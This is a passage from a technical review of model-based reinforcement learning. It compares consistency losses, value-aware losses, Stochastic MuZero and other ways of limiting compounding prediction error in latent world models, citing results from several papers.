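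Training can repair some of this within the training unroll length, where g can learn that 0 leads to 2 and f can learn to return 1 at 0. But this only works if no real situation has a latent state at or near 0. If one does, and it is worth 0, f cannot return both 0 and 1.

The design of the loss also affects how strongly it forces g to predict the average. TD-MPC compares latent states directly, so the average is the only minimum. EfficientZero applies its predictor network P2 only to the unrolled side, so g can predict a separate latent state that represents "either −1 or +1" and has its own value. P2 only has to map that state to the average direction of the two projections. This flexibility helps here, although it also lets EfficientZero's loss miss mismatched states. But if the two projections point in exactly opposite directions, every prediction has an average cosine of 0 and the loss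 gives no guidance.

### Calibrated and uncalibrated losses

Voelcker and colleagues, who proved that a deterministic latent model can predict expected values, also asked in the same 2025 paper when value-based losses lead to the right model. They describe a family of losses with two settings, m and b. The model runs for m steps, and the loss compares the value at the state it reaches with a target that contains the next b real rewards:

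( v_t^m − sg( u_(t+m+1) + … + γ^(b−1) u_(t+m+b) + γ^b v_(t+m+b) ) )²

Here v_(t+m+b) is the estimated value of the real state b steps later. MuZero's value loss uses b of at least 1, and b = 10 in Atari. When m = 0, the model isn't used, and the loss is ordinary model-free value learning. When b = 0, the target is the estimated value of the state that really followed. This version, iterative value-aware model learning (IterVAML), trains only the model, so the value function has to be learned another way.

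A loss is uncalibrated if it can be lower for a wrong model than for a correct one, even with unlimited data. Voelcker and colleagues prove that every loss in the family with m of at least 1 is uncalibrated when the model is random, meaning it draws its next state from a probability distribution.

Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, so the expected value is 5. A perfect random model also draws 0 or 10, but independently of the real outcome. The two draws differ by 10 half the time, so the average squared gap is 50. A wrong model that always predicts a state worth 4 is off by 4 or 6, so its average squared gap is 26, and it gets a lower loss than the perfect model.

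The expected loss is the sum of the squared error of the model's average value, the variance of the values the model draws, and the variance of the real values, which no model can change. For the perfect model these terms are 0, 25 and 25, and for the wrong one they are 1, 0 and 25. The perfect model therefore has the higher loss, 50 against 26, because the values it draws are as random as the game's.

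Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several next states from the model, estimating the variance of their values, and subtracting its contribution. The perfect model then scores 25 and the wrong one 26. They call this calibrated value-aware model learning (CVAML). The correction only needs extra samples from the model, whereas in the classic version of this problem it would need several real outcomes from the same state, which an agent rarely has.

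When b is at least 1, the loss also trains the value function, which causes a second bias. Suppose the model draws the state worth 10 while the agent lands in the one worth 0. The loss then pushes the value of the first state towards 0. Even if the model is perfect, both values drift towards 5 over many updates, and a search can no longer distinguish the good outcome from the bad one. Subtracting the variance corrects the average but not the value of each state. The paper therefore recommends training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with a separate one. MuZero is partly protected because it also trains values on encoded states, where m is 0.

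### Why a deterministic model can be enough, and what the consistency loss changes

A deterministic model draws no random values, so it has no variance to penalise. Voelcker and colleagues classify both MuZero's loss and IterVAML as calibrated for deterministic models, even in random environments.

The proof that a good deterministic model exists uses the intermediate value theorem. The expected value of the next state lies between the lowest and highest state values. If the state space is connected and the value function is continuous, some state has exactly that expected value, and the model can predict it. In the example with −1 and +1, a model that always predicts +1 gets the value right, although it predicts the wrong state half the time. The proof does not show that training will find such a model, and it covers only a single step. The predicted state has the right value but may have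 the wrong successors, so a search that continues from it can still go wrong.

A consistency loss pulls the model away from this solution, because its minimum in the example is at 0 and not at +1 or −1. Suppose that V(z) = z² is fixed, the value loss is (ẑ² − 1)², and the consistency loss has weight β. The total is

(ẑ² − 1)² + β(ẑ² + 1)

and it is smallest when ẑ² = 1 − β/2. With β = 1 the model predicts a value of 0.5, half the true one. With β = 2 or more it predicts 0, as if the value loss were not there. Voelcker and colleagues note that the two losses agree on the best model only if the value function is affine in the latent state, and that a latent space with this property may be hard to learn in complex environments.

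A random model has less of this problem. In the experiments, the random model predicts a normal distribution for each entry of the next latent state, and its consistency loss is lower when it gives the real next state a higher probability. If the next state is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the fitted distribution has mean 0 and variance 1. With V(z) = z², the average value under that distribution is 1, which is correct. But the result depends on the value function. With V(z) = z⁴, the true average is still 1, while the fitted distribution gives 3.

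### Tests on small random problems

Voelcker and colleagues tested the losses on Garnet problems, which are small, randomly generated environments. Each environment had 50 states, and each state had 10 possible next states. They varied the transitions from nearly deterministic to equally likely among the possible next states. The models were tables of probabilities, some too small to represent the environment exactly. The task was to estimate the values of a fixed policy, using the true rewards.

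Over 1,000 such problems, calibration made no difference in nearly deterministic environments. In more random environments, calibrated IterVAML reliably had the lowest value error. MuZero's loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models start out highly random and the value function learns from their random predictions. The corrected MuZero loss also struggled in environments with little randomness. It reduced the value error faster than the model's variance, and training tended to get stuck.

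Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues had already run a similar test on 16 problems in *λ-models* (2023). Each state had one main next state and nine others that shared the remaining probability. The table gives the value errors for models large enough to represent the environment. The last column is for models trained by maximum likelihood, which fits the observed transitions without regard to value.

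| Probability of the main next state | IterVAML | MuZero | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0017 | 2.55 | 0.0017 |
| 0.75 | 0.0027 | 2.51 | 0.0026 |
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0.0048 | 0.0044 |

MuZero's error was around a thousand times larger in the two random environments and small in the deterministic one. Learning the values from the model's own predictions, while keeping MuZero's model loss, made the error almost the same as IterVAML's. The problem is therefore how MuZero's loss trains the value function. These tabular models are random, but MuZero's usual latent model is deterministic, so the result applies directly only to versions of MuZero that sample their next state.

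A value-based loss had an advantage when the models were smaller. With tables of rank 10, where each state had only 10 numbers to describe its transitions, IterVAML's error was 0.058 at a main probability of 0.5, compared with 0.273 for maximum likelihood.

### Simulated robots

The 2025 paper also tested the losses on three humanoid tasks and four dog tasks, which use the hardest simulated robots in a standard benchmark. It reports 20 runs per task in one place and 30 in another. The agents followed TD-MPC's design, with either a deterministic or a stochastic latent model, and all had a consistency loss. During training, the agents unrolled the model for one step, and the corrected losses used four samples from the model.

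- For MuZero's loss, the correction clearly improved performance on the humanoid tasks. It mattered less on the dog tasks, and less for IterVAML.
- Random models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks, although the simulator itself is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that a random model makes it harder for the value function to exploit model errors.
- On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model with IterVAML did best overall.

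Calibration made IterVAML's models more random, as the theory predicts, but did not noticeably lower their value-prediction loss. These experiments test random models in a deterministic simulator, so they can't show how much harm a consistency loss does by averaging different outcomes.

The 2023 paper made the environment random by adding noise to the actions in Humanoid Run, a task in which a simulated human body has to run. It added the noise after the agent recorded each action and before the simulator carried it out, so the agent could not know exactly what its body had done. The noise was uniform, within ±0.2 in the small-noise setting and ±0.4 in the large-noise setting. Three agents, with eight runs each, used the same deterministic latent model and consistency loss. One added MuZero's loss, another added IterVAML, and the baseline had no value-based loss for its model.

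With small noise, all three agents kept their performance. With large noise, the agent with MuZero's value-based loss fell to the level of the baseline. The agent with IterVAML also got worse, but by less. A second kind of noise, drawn from two overlapping bell curves on either side of the intended action, gave the same pattern.

The theory explains this only partly. The proof of bias in the 2023 paper assumes a random model, and under the later analysis, a deterministic model with MuZero's loss is calibrated. The consistency loss may be one cause. It places the unrolled state among the encoded ones, so when MuZero's loss trains the value network towards an average return at the unrolled state, the values of nearby real situations may also change. The experiment did not test this, because all three agents had the consistency loss.

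### Is the bias worth accepting?

In their 2023 paper, Voelcker and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency loss biases the model, but they still call it necessary for good performance and leave an unbiased replacement to future work. The loss gives the model a useful target while the value function is still mostly wrong.

There is strong evidence that the consistency loss helps on hard control tasks. In the 2025 experiments, agents without the consistency loss failed completely on the humanoid tasks, as did agents with the consistency loss but no value-based loss, so the agents needed both. In the 2023 experiments, removing both the consistency loss and the latent space made IterVAML break down, and none of its eight runs got past 100,000 steps. MuZero's loss was an exception. It worked better without the added consistency term when the model predicted observations directly.

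How much harm the bias does depends on the kind of randomness. Noise on a robot's joints spreads the next state over many similar states, so their average is close to a possible state. A die roll or a drawn card can lead to very different positions, and their average may resemble none of them. The control experiments show that the bias is tolerable in the first case, but they don't test the second.

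### When actions reveal what happened

A deterministic model that matches its data perfectly can also mislead in a random environment. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) shows this with a small game in which an agent in a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. An agent that always hugs would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average.

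A sensible agent hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies, so its data contains almost no cases of hugging a grizzly. A model that receives only the starting state and the actions learns that "visit the forest, then hug" earns almost 1, because hugs in the data nearly always occur with teddies, even though hugging doesn't cause the bear to be a teddy. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, it will choose the forest when it plans with this model, although even the best policy there earns only 0.5.

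A consistency loss would not correct this error. Nearly every hug in the data is of a teddy, so the unrolled state would closely match its target, the encoded state that follows the hug. The loss would therefore be low even though the plan is wrong.

MuZero has some protection, as Rezende and colleagues explain. After the first action, the value network gives the correct value, 0.5, because the agent hasn't yet chosen between hugging and running. The policy prior also helps if hugging isn't the most likely action. But more search weakens the first safeguard. If the second simulation through the forest follows the hug and returns 1, the average rises to 0.75, above the 0.6 for staying at home.

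One remedy is to give the model an extra input at each step, such as the action the agent intended before random exploration changed it. During planning, the model predicts this intention and samples from its prediction. An intention to hug means the bear is probably a teddy, so the planner can consider the two cases separately. On a random version of Minipacman, with all models trained on data from the same fixed policy, search earned visibly less reward with the ordinary model than with the corrected one. A MuZero-style search using the corrected model found a much better policy than the one that had produced the data.

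### Stochastic MuZero

A model can represent the possible next states separately instead of averaging them. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a discrete code for each possible effect of an action and searched over both actions and codes. In chess, with the opponent's replies treated as chance, this agent beat a version of MuZero that learns from recorded games. Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into Stochastic MuZero in the paper that the blog post summarises.

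Stochastic MuZero splits each step into two parts. The first network takes a latent state and an action and predicts an afterstate, which represents the situation after the action but before the random event. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls the dice. The second network takes the afterstate and a chance outcome and predicts the next latent state. Both networks are deterministic, so all the randomness is in the choice of outcome. Another network predicts the afterstate's value and the probability of each outcome.

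The outcomes have no labels, so the agent has to learn them. During training, an encoder maps the actual next observation to one of a fixed set of codes. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) lists 32 codes for all the experiments. The dynamics network takes the code and the afterstate as input, and the loss adds three terms to MuZero's: one for the value of the afterstate, one for the predicted probability of the code, and one that keeps the encoder's output close to a valid code.

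The search tree alternates between latent states, where the search picks an action with the PUCT formula as in MuZero, and afterstates, where it samples an outcome according to the predicted probabilities. In the example with −1 and +1, one code would lead to −1 and another to +1. Both states can occur, and the search values each at 1, so averaging the two values gives the correct result.

This also removes the problem with the bears, as long as the codes distinguish them, because the code identifies the bear before the model evaluates a hug. It would give a consistency loss a definite target too, since each afterstate and code should lead to one next state. Stochastic MuZero's published loss contains no consistency term.

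The method has been tested most clearly on three games, and Schrittwieser's post reports the results.

- In Go, which has no chance, Stochastic MuZero matched MuZero, and the model learned to predict a single outcome.
- In backgammon, it learned 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. It beat the Grandmaster setting of the program GNUbg, which examines several million positions per move, with a much smaller search.
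- In 2048, a puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after each move, it strongly outperformed MuZero. It also beat earlier agents that had access to the game's simulator.

*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports that Stochastic MuZero averages about 510,000 points in 2048, which it describes only as comparable to other learning methods. The gap between this score and MuZero's is the most direct evidence that a deterministic latent model lowers a MuZero-style agent's performance in a random game. It is weaker evidence about consistency losses, because neither agent's standard loss includes one.

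Representing chance also limits how far ahead the search can look. Each simulation still adds one node, but a real move now takes two levels of the tree, so the 100 simulations per move used for 2048 can look at most 50 moves ahead. The search also needs enough samples to cover the likely outcomes. For Leduc poker, a small card game, the pseudocode sets 1,600 simulations because there are many possible chance outcomes. If a game has more than 32 outcomes, several must share a code, and the model again averages over the outcomes within each code. Backgammon has 21 outcomes and 2048 has at most 30, since a new tile of 2 or 4 can appear in at most 15 empty squares, so both games fit within the limit.

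Modeling outcomes separately removes the error caused by averaging them, but errors from imperfect training remain and can still compound along each sampled path.

The later paper *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses a related program, Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, with the same afterstates and chance nodes. Discrete outcomes have also spread to self-supervised models for robot control. *Discrete Codebook World Models* (2025) replaces the continuous latent state of agents such as TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC, with a random choice among discrete codes. It reports better results on control tasks where the agent observes the physical state directly.

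## Other ways to limit the error, compared with consistency losses

A consistency loss mainly reduces error in the first five steps, on actions the agent has already tried. Other methods address other causes of compounding error. Some could replace a consistency loss, but several include one or work alongside it.

### Rewards that are hard to time

EfficientZero does not predict rewards one at a time, because Ye and colleagues found that such predictions had large errors even when the agent had enough data, and that these errors added up in deep search trees. They attribute the errors to state aliasing, meaning that after several applications of g, the unrolled state is too inaccurate to show exactly when a reward occurs. They give the example of Pong, where an observer who sees a player stand still while the ball flies past can tell early on that the player will lose a point, but not at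 exactly which step.

The search doesn't need the exact time of each reward, because it uses only the discounted sum of the rewards on a path. EfficientZero predicts this sum, called the value prefix, directly. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, reads the unrolled states in order and outputs the sum so far at each state. Training compares each of these sums with the real one.

Suppose the player loses a point at step three, but the model predicts that this happens at step four. If the model predicts each step's reward separately, it makes two errors of size 1. If it predicts the undiscounted sum of rewards up to each step, it is wrong only at step three, because the sum is right from step four onward.

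In principle, both methods estimate the same quantity, because the expected sum of rewards equals the sum of the expected rewards. The gain must therefore come from how well the networks learn from limited data. This fits the Pong test, in which separate reward prediction did better on the training data but much worse on the validation data. That network had probably memorised exact reward times that it could not predict in new games. The LSTM may also benefit from its memory of earlier, more accurate states.

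Removing the value prefix cut EfficientZero's mean score on Atari 100k by 24 per cent, while removing the consistency loss cut it by 55 per cent. With more data, the prefix seemed to help early in training but less later. It leaves the latent states unchanged, so a wrong state deep in the tree still gives a wrong policy prior and a wrong value. In Go or chess it would do almost nothing, because the only reward comes at the end of the game.

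### Keeping the history

MuZero's dynamics network receives only its own last output and the next action, so whatever one step loses stays lost. *UniZero* (2024) replaces this network with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which reads a whole sequence of recent latent states and actions:

(r_t^1, z_t^1) = g(z_(t−H)^0, a_(t−H), …, z_t^0, a_t)

When the transformer predicts a later state, it can still use an accurate early one.

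The paper's criticism that MuZero-style agents search from an inaccurate root applies only to a variant called "MuZero w/ Context", which starts its search from a state unrolled from an earlier observation so that the root contains some history. Standard MuZero encodes the current observation at every move, so its root has no accumulated error. The objection to standard MuZero is that its root contains only information from the encoder's input. In the Pong experiments that input was one frame or four, whereas the encoder of Schrittwieser and colleagues received 32 frames and therefore lost less information.

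*UniZero* also argues against consistency losses. If the encoder sees a single frame, the target contains nothing about earlier frames, so the loss trains the unrolled state to drop that information. In Pong, MuZero with EfficientZero's loss learned quickly with four frames but failed to converge within 500,000 steps with one, which doesn't show which way the ball is moving. But a single frame also gives the root less information, with or without the loss, so this result doesn't show that the loss caused the failure. UniZero did best in both settings, and the variant with unrolled roots did badly in both.

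The transformer matters most when the agent needs a long memory. In VisualMatch, the agent sees a coloured room for one step, spends a long time among distractions, and then must choose the block of the same colour. UniZero kept a high success rate as the delay grew, while MuZero did poorly at every delay. When a single model learned eight Atari games at once, UniZero's mean score was 0.46 and MuZero's was 0.22. These scores don't measure how fast errors grow with depth.

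During planning, UniZero still predicts each latent state in the search tree from earlier predicted ones, as MuZero does. It also has a consistency loss, ‖z_t^1 − sg(h_m(o_(t+1)))‖², which is TD-MPC's loss at a depth of one. In training, its transformer always receives encoded states as input and never its own predictions, whereas EfficientZero's dynamics network receives its own predictions from the second step on. This may be a weakness. In Pong, longer training sequences did not always improve the score, and the paper suggests that errors during the search are the likely reason.

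### Stopping predictions from blowing up

Some models fail because their predictions grow without limit. Ni and colleagues, who trained models of the physical state of simulated robots, prevent this with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network to a fixed length. Their model predicts the change in the state s:

ŝ′ = s + Wᵀ ReLU(LN(ψ(s, a)))

Here ψ(s, a) is a vector of k features, LN is the normalisation, ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and W is a matrix of weights. LN outputs a vector with norm √k, so one step can move the state by at most √k·‖W‖, and H steps by at most H·√k·‖W‖. With k = 256 and ‖W‖ = 0.1, for example, the limit is 1.6 for one step and 80 for fifty. The limit grows linearly with H even if the Lipschitz constant L is above 1.

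To test this, they took models from six training datasets and ran each along the recorded actions of three sets of trajectories, for 18 combinations in total. In some of these, the test trajectories came from the training dataset. They stopped a rollout only when its numbers became too large for the computer to represent. Without layer normalisation, the 95th-percentile error exploded in 16 of the 18 combinations and the median error in 12. In one combination, the predictions began to diverge after about ten steps. With layer normalisation, no errors exploded. The two combinations that stayed stable without it used models trained on the most varied data and tested on random actions. For models trained on random actions, the median error exploded when the test actions came from better policies, but not when they were also random.

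Limiting the size of a prediction does not make it accurate. MuZero already has a stricter limit because it rescales every latent state to lie between 0 and 1, so layer normalisation would probably help it less than it helped these robot models. UniZero limits its latent states with SimNorm, which divides each state into groups and makes the entries in each group positive, with a sum of 1. In Pong and VisualMatch, SimNorm worked better than a softmax or a sigmoid.

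Normalisation and consistency losses are therefore complementary. A normalised network's output stays within its limit at any depth and after any action, including actions the agent has never tried, for which a consistency loss has no data. But the consistency loss provides information about which state is correct, which the limit does not.

### Training on the quantities the planner uses

A goal-seeking planner scores states predicted many steps ahead, and the latent distance it uses may be only weakly related to how hard the goal is to reach. Li and colleagues address both problems with RC-aux, a training method they added to LeWM.

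The first change replaces LeWM's one-step loss with a loss over K steps, in which the model runs on its own outputs:

Σ_(k=1..K) w_k ‖z_t^k − z_(t+k)^0‖²

This is a consistency loss, much like the one de Vries and colleagues added to MuZero, with a weight w_k for each depth.

The other change adds a small network R(z, z′, h) that estimates whether the agent can get from z to z′ within h steps. Its labels come from recorded trajectories. If a trajectory took 12 steps from one state to another, the label is 1 for h = 15 and 0 for h = 8, so the network has to take h into account. Pairs from different trajectories get the label 0. Some training pairs start from predicted states, because the planner will apply R to those.

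The planner multiplies the squared distance to the goal by max(m, 1 − λR), where R is the highest estimate along the plan and m is a small positive number. With λ = 0.85 and R = 0.9, the product is 23.5 per cent of the squared distance, so the planner favours plans that pass through states from which the goal is within reach.

The table shows the percentage of successful episodes on two tasks when only the training changes and the planner still uses the plain distance.

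| Training | TwoRoom | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss, trained for longer | 84.8 | 52.8 |
| Multi-step loss only | 86.4 | 69.6 |
| Reachability only | 92.4 | 60.0 |
| Both | 93.2 | 74.8 |

With R in the planning cost as well, success rose to 98.0 per cent on TwoRoom and 83.6 per cent on Wall. Among the other three tasks, success rose by 4.4 points on Reacher and 3.2 on Cube, both less than the standard deviation between groups of test episodes, and fell by 0.4 on PushT. The extra network increases the number of parameters by 3.7 per cent and adds less than a millisecond to a planning calculation that takes about 34 milliseconds.

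On Wall, changing only the consistency loss from one-step to multi-step added 16.8 points, which is direct evidence that a multi-step loss can lead to better plans. The same change added only 1.6 points on TwoRoom. Singh found that latent distance was a poor guide to real distance on TwoRoom, which may be why training on reachability helped more there than better prediction did.

MuZero has less need for RC-aux because its value network already estimates how promising a state is, and its training covers states unrolled up to five steps. The reachability labels are also imperfect, because they count the steps the recorded agent took, which is more than it needed if it wandered.

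### Shorter chains of predictions

A model that predicts many steps at once needs to be applied fewer times to look equally far ahead. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, trained a model to predict where the agent will be after following a given policy for a random number of steps. The average is 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 steps for γ = 0.98 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The planner then searches over sequences of policies, such as "go to this point, then to that one", instead of single actions. The model works with the physical state of a simulated robot, not learned latent states.

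Long jumps do not remove the error entirely, because the model learns them partly from its own predictions and errors can accumulate during training. To reduce this, Farebrother and colleagues added a horizon-consistency objective, which trains one long jump to agree with a short jump followed by a long one, both from the model itself. Despite its name, the objective doesn't compare predictions with encoded observations. They applied it to only a quarter of each training batch on the maze tasks and an eighth on the block-moving tasks, because errors in the model's predictions could otherwise build up.

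At an average jump of 200 steps, the objective lowered the prediction error in all 14 comparisons, by 2 to 28 per cent. Planning success rose by an average of only 5 per cent in relative terms. Farebrother and colleagues explain that their planner uses jumps of 50 to 100 steps, and that the model was already accurate enough at that range to rank plans correctly. Hamrick and colleagues' results on shallow search in MuZero are consistent with this explanation.

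The jumps themselves made a much bigger difference. On long tasks, planning with them succeeded about three times as often as planning single actions with a one-step model of the same design. On the task with four blocks, the strongest set of policies succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts without planning and 67 per cent with it. The comparison with the one-step model does not isolate compounding error, because the planner using jumps also searched over whole policies, which makes a long task easier to search. MuZero chooses between single actions, so it would need a set of trained policies to use such a model. Farebrother and colleagues leave jumps in a learned latent space to future work.

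Another way to shorten the chain of predictions is to stop early and use a learned value to estimate the return from the remaining steps. MuZero does this at every new node in its search tree, and TD-MPC does it after five steps. However, the learned value may be wrong. Ni and colleagues tested different rollout lengths for agents that learned from fixed recordings and from sequences generated by the model. The table gives the average score over 12 robot datasets, where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

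| Length of each rollout | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 14.8 |
| 10 steps | 24.8 |
| 256 steps | 70.6 |
| Until the models disagree too much | 80.1 |

Short rollouts failed because the value network rated unfamiliar actions far too highly. With a discount of 0.99, the value at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.97 after 3 steps and 0.08 after 256, so longer rollouts rely much more on predicted rewards. These agents could not discover the overestimates by trying the actions. MuZero and TD-MPC normally can, which is probably why short horizons work for them. When an agent cannot collect new data, a longer rollout may be less risky than relying on the value network.

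### Using the model's uncertainty

MuZero's search gives a value the same weight whether it comes from a familiar line of play or one the agent has never tried. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) extends the search to account for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data rather than chance. The search passes this uncertainty up the tree along with the values.

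They use it for exploration and test it on Deep Sea, a grid task in which only one long, exact sequence of actions leads to the reward. With two actions and 30 steps, random play would find that sequence about once in a billion attempts. AlphaZero and MuZero were practically unable to solve the versions tested. The new search solved them much faster than an otherwise equivalent method that estimates uncertainty without search.

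Exploration can reduce model error indirectly. Once the agent has played an unfamiliar action, training can correct g there, and the resulting observation can serve as the target for a consistency loss. The two methods could therefore work well together, although the Deep Sea results measure exploration, not prediction error.

A search that seeks out uncertain actions also relies on the least accurate parts of the model. To protect a single move from model error, the agent would have to penalize uncertain actions instead. Ni and colleagues tried this by subtracting a penalty from the predicted rewards. On the same 12 robot datasets, small penalties left the average score at about 80, and the largest lowered it to 57.4. One dataset's score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 with a moderate penalty, so the best setting differs from task to task.

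Estimating uncertainty can also take a lot of computation. Ni and colleagues measure the disagreement between 100 separately initialised models, and their average score fell to 65.9 when they used only five. Training 128 models took 6 hours, compared with 1.2 hours for eight. In MuZero, an ensemble would require several dynamics network calls in every simulation.

### Reconstruction and errors in the first state

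A reconstruction loss makes the latent state keep the information in the image, so the encoder can't collapse. The reconstruction target also doesn't depend on the encoder, unlike the target in a consistency loss.

Reconstruction losses have had mixed results in MuZero-style agents. Reconstruction worked better than the consistency loss in Scholz and colleagues' small control tasks, but worse on new Procgen levels, and it mostly lowered scores in Popovici's Atari runs. In *UniZero*, adding a reconstruction loss had a negligible effect in Pong and VisualMatch. UniZero already had a loss on the next latent state, so this result only suggests that reconstruction adds little to a consistency loss.

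Reconstruction might help more when the images change after training. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them with new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, scored 635 on simulated control tasks and 64 on robot manipulation. TD-MPC2, which has a consistency loss and no decoder, scored 599 and 40. The two agents differ in many other ways, so the decoder may not explain the gap.

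In this setting, the encoder's first output is already wrong. The bound on compounding error assumed that the first state was correct (d_0 = 0). When d_0 is not 0, the bound has an extra term, L^k·d_0, and the first error can grow with every step. A standard consistency loss does not prevent this, because the training data does not include the altered images.

Park and colleagues modified the consistency loss. They shift all the images in each batch slightly and blend unrelated pictures into half of them. The model unrolls from both halves, but its targets are always encodings of the shifted images without blending, so it learns to reach the same states despite the added pictures. A further loss pulls the encodings of the two versions of a frame together. This raised TD-MPC2's scores from 599 to 778 and from 40 to 132, ahead of every other method they tested. Blending pictures into the whole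 batch reached only 48 per cent of the full method's score on the control tasks.

### How the methods compare

Only the value prefix can be compared directly with the consistency loss, because Ye and colleagues removed each one separately from the same agent and tested both versions on the same 26 games. Most of the other evidence comes from planners that differ from MuZero in ways that affect how errors build up.

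| Method | Cause it addresses | Cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss | Error in the first few latent predictions | Encoding the later observations in each update | Removing it cut EfficientZero's mean score by 55%; mixed results in plain MuZero |
| Value prefix | Rewards predicted at the wrong step | A small recurrent network | Removing it cut EfficientZero's mean score by 24%; lower validation error in Pong |
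| Transformer over the history | Information lost from earlier steps | A transformer and a stored history | Higher scores than MuZero, especially on memory tasks |
| Layer normalisation | Predictions that grow without limit | Almost none | Errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests without it, in models of physical states |
| RC-aux | Short training unrolls and misleading distances to the goal | 3.7% more parameters | Higher success on four of five tasks, in a planner without rewards |
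| Jumpy models | Long chains of predictions | A set of trained policies | About three times the success of single-action planning on long tasks, with physical states |
| Uncertainty in the search | Actions the agent has not tried | Uncertainty estimates, sometimes from many models | Faster exploration in Deep Sea |
| Reconstruction | Information missing from the latent state | A decoder, and capacity spent on irrelevant detail | Gains in small tasks, little or none in Atari |
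| Short horizon with a learned value | Long chains of predictions | None in MuZero, which already has a value network | Two steps are enough in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks; very low scores when learning from fixed recordings |
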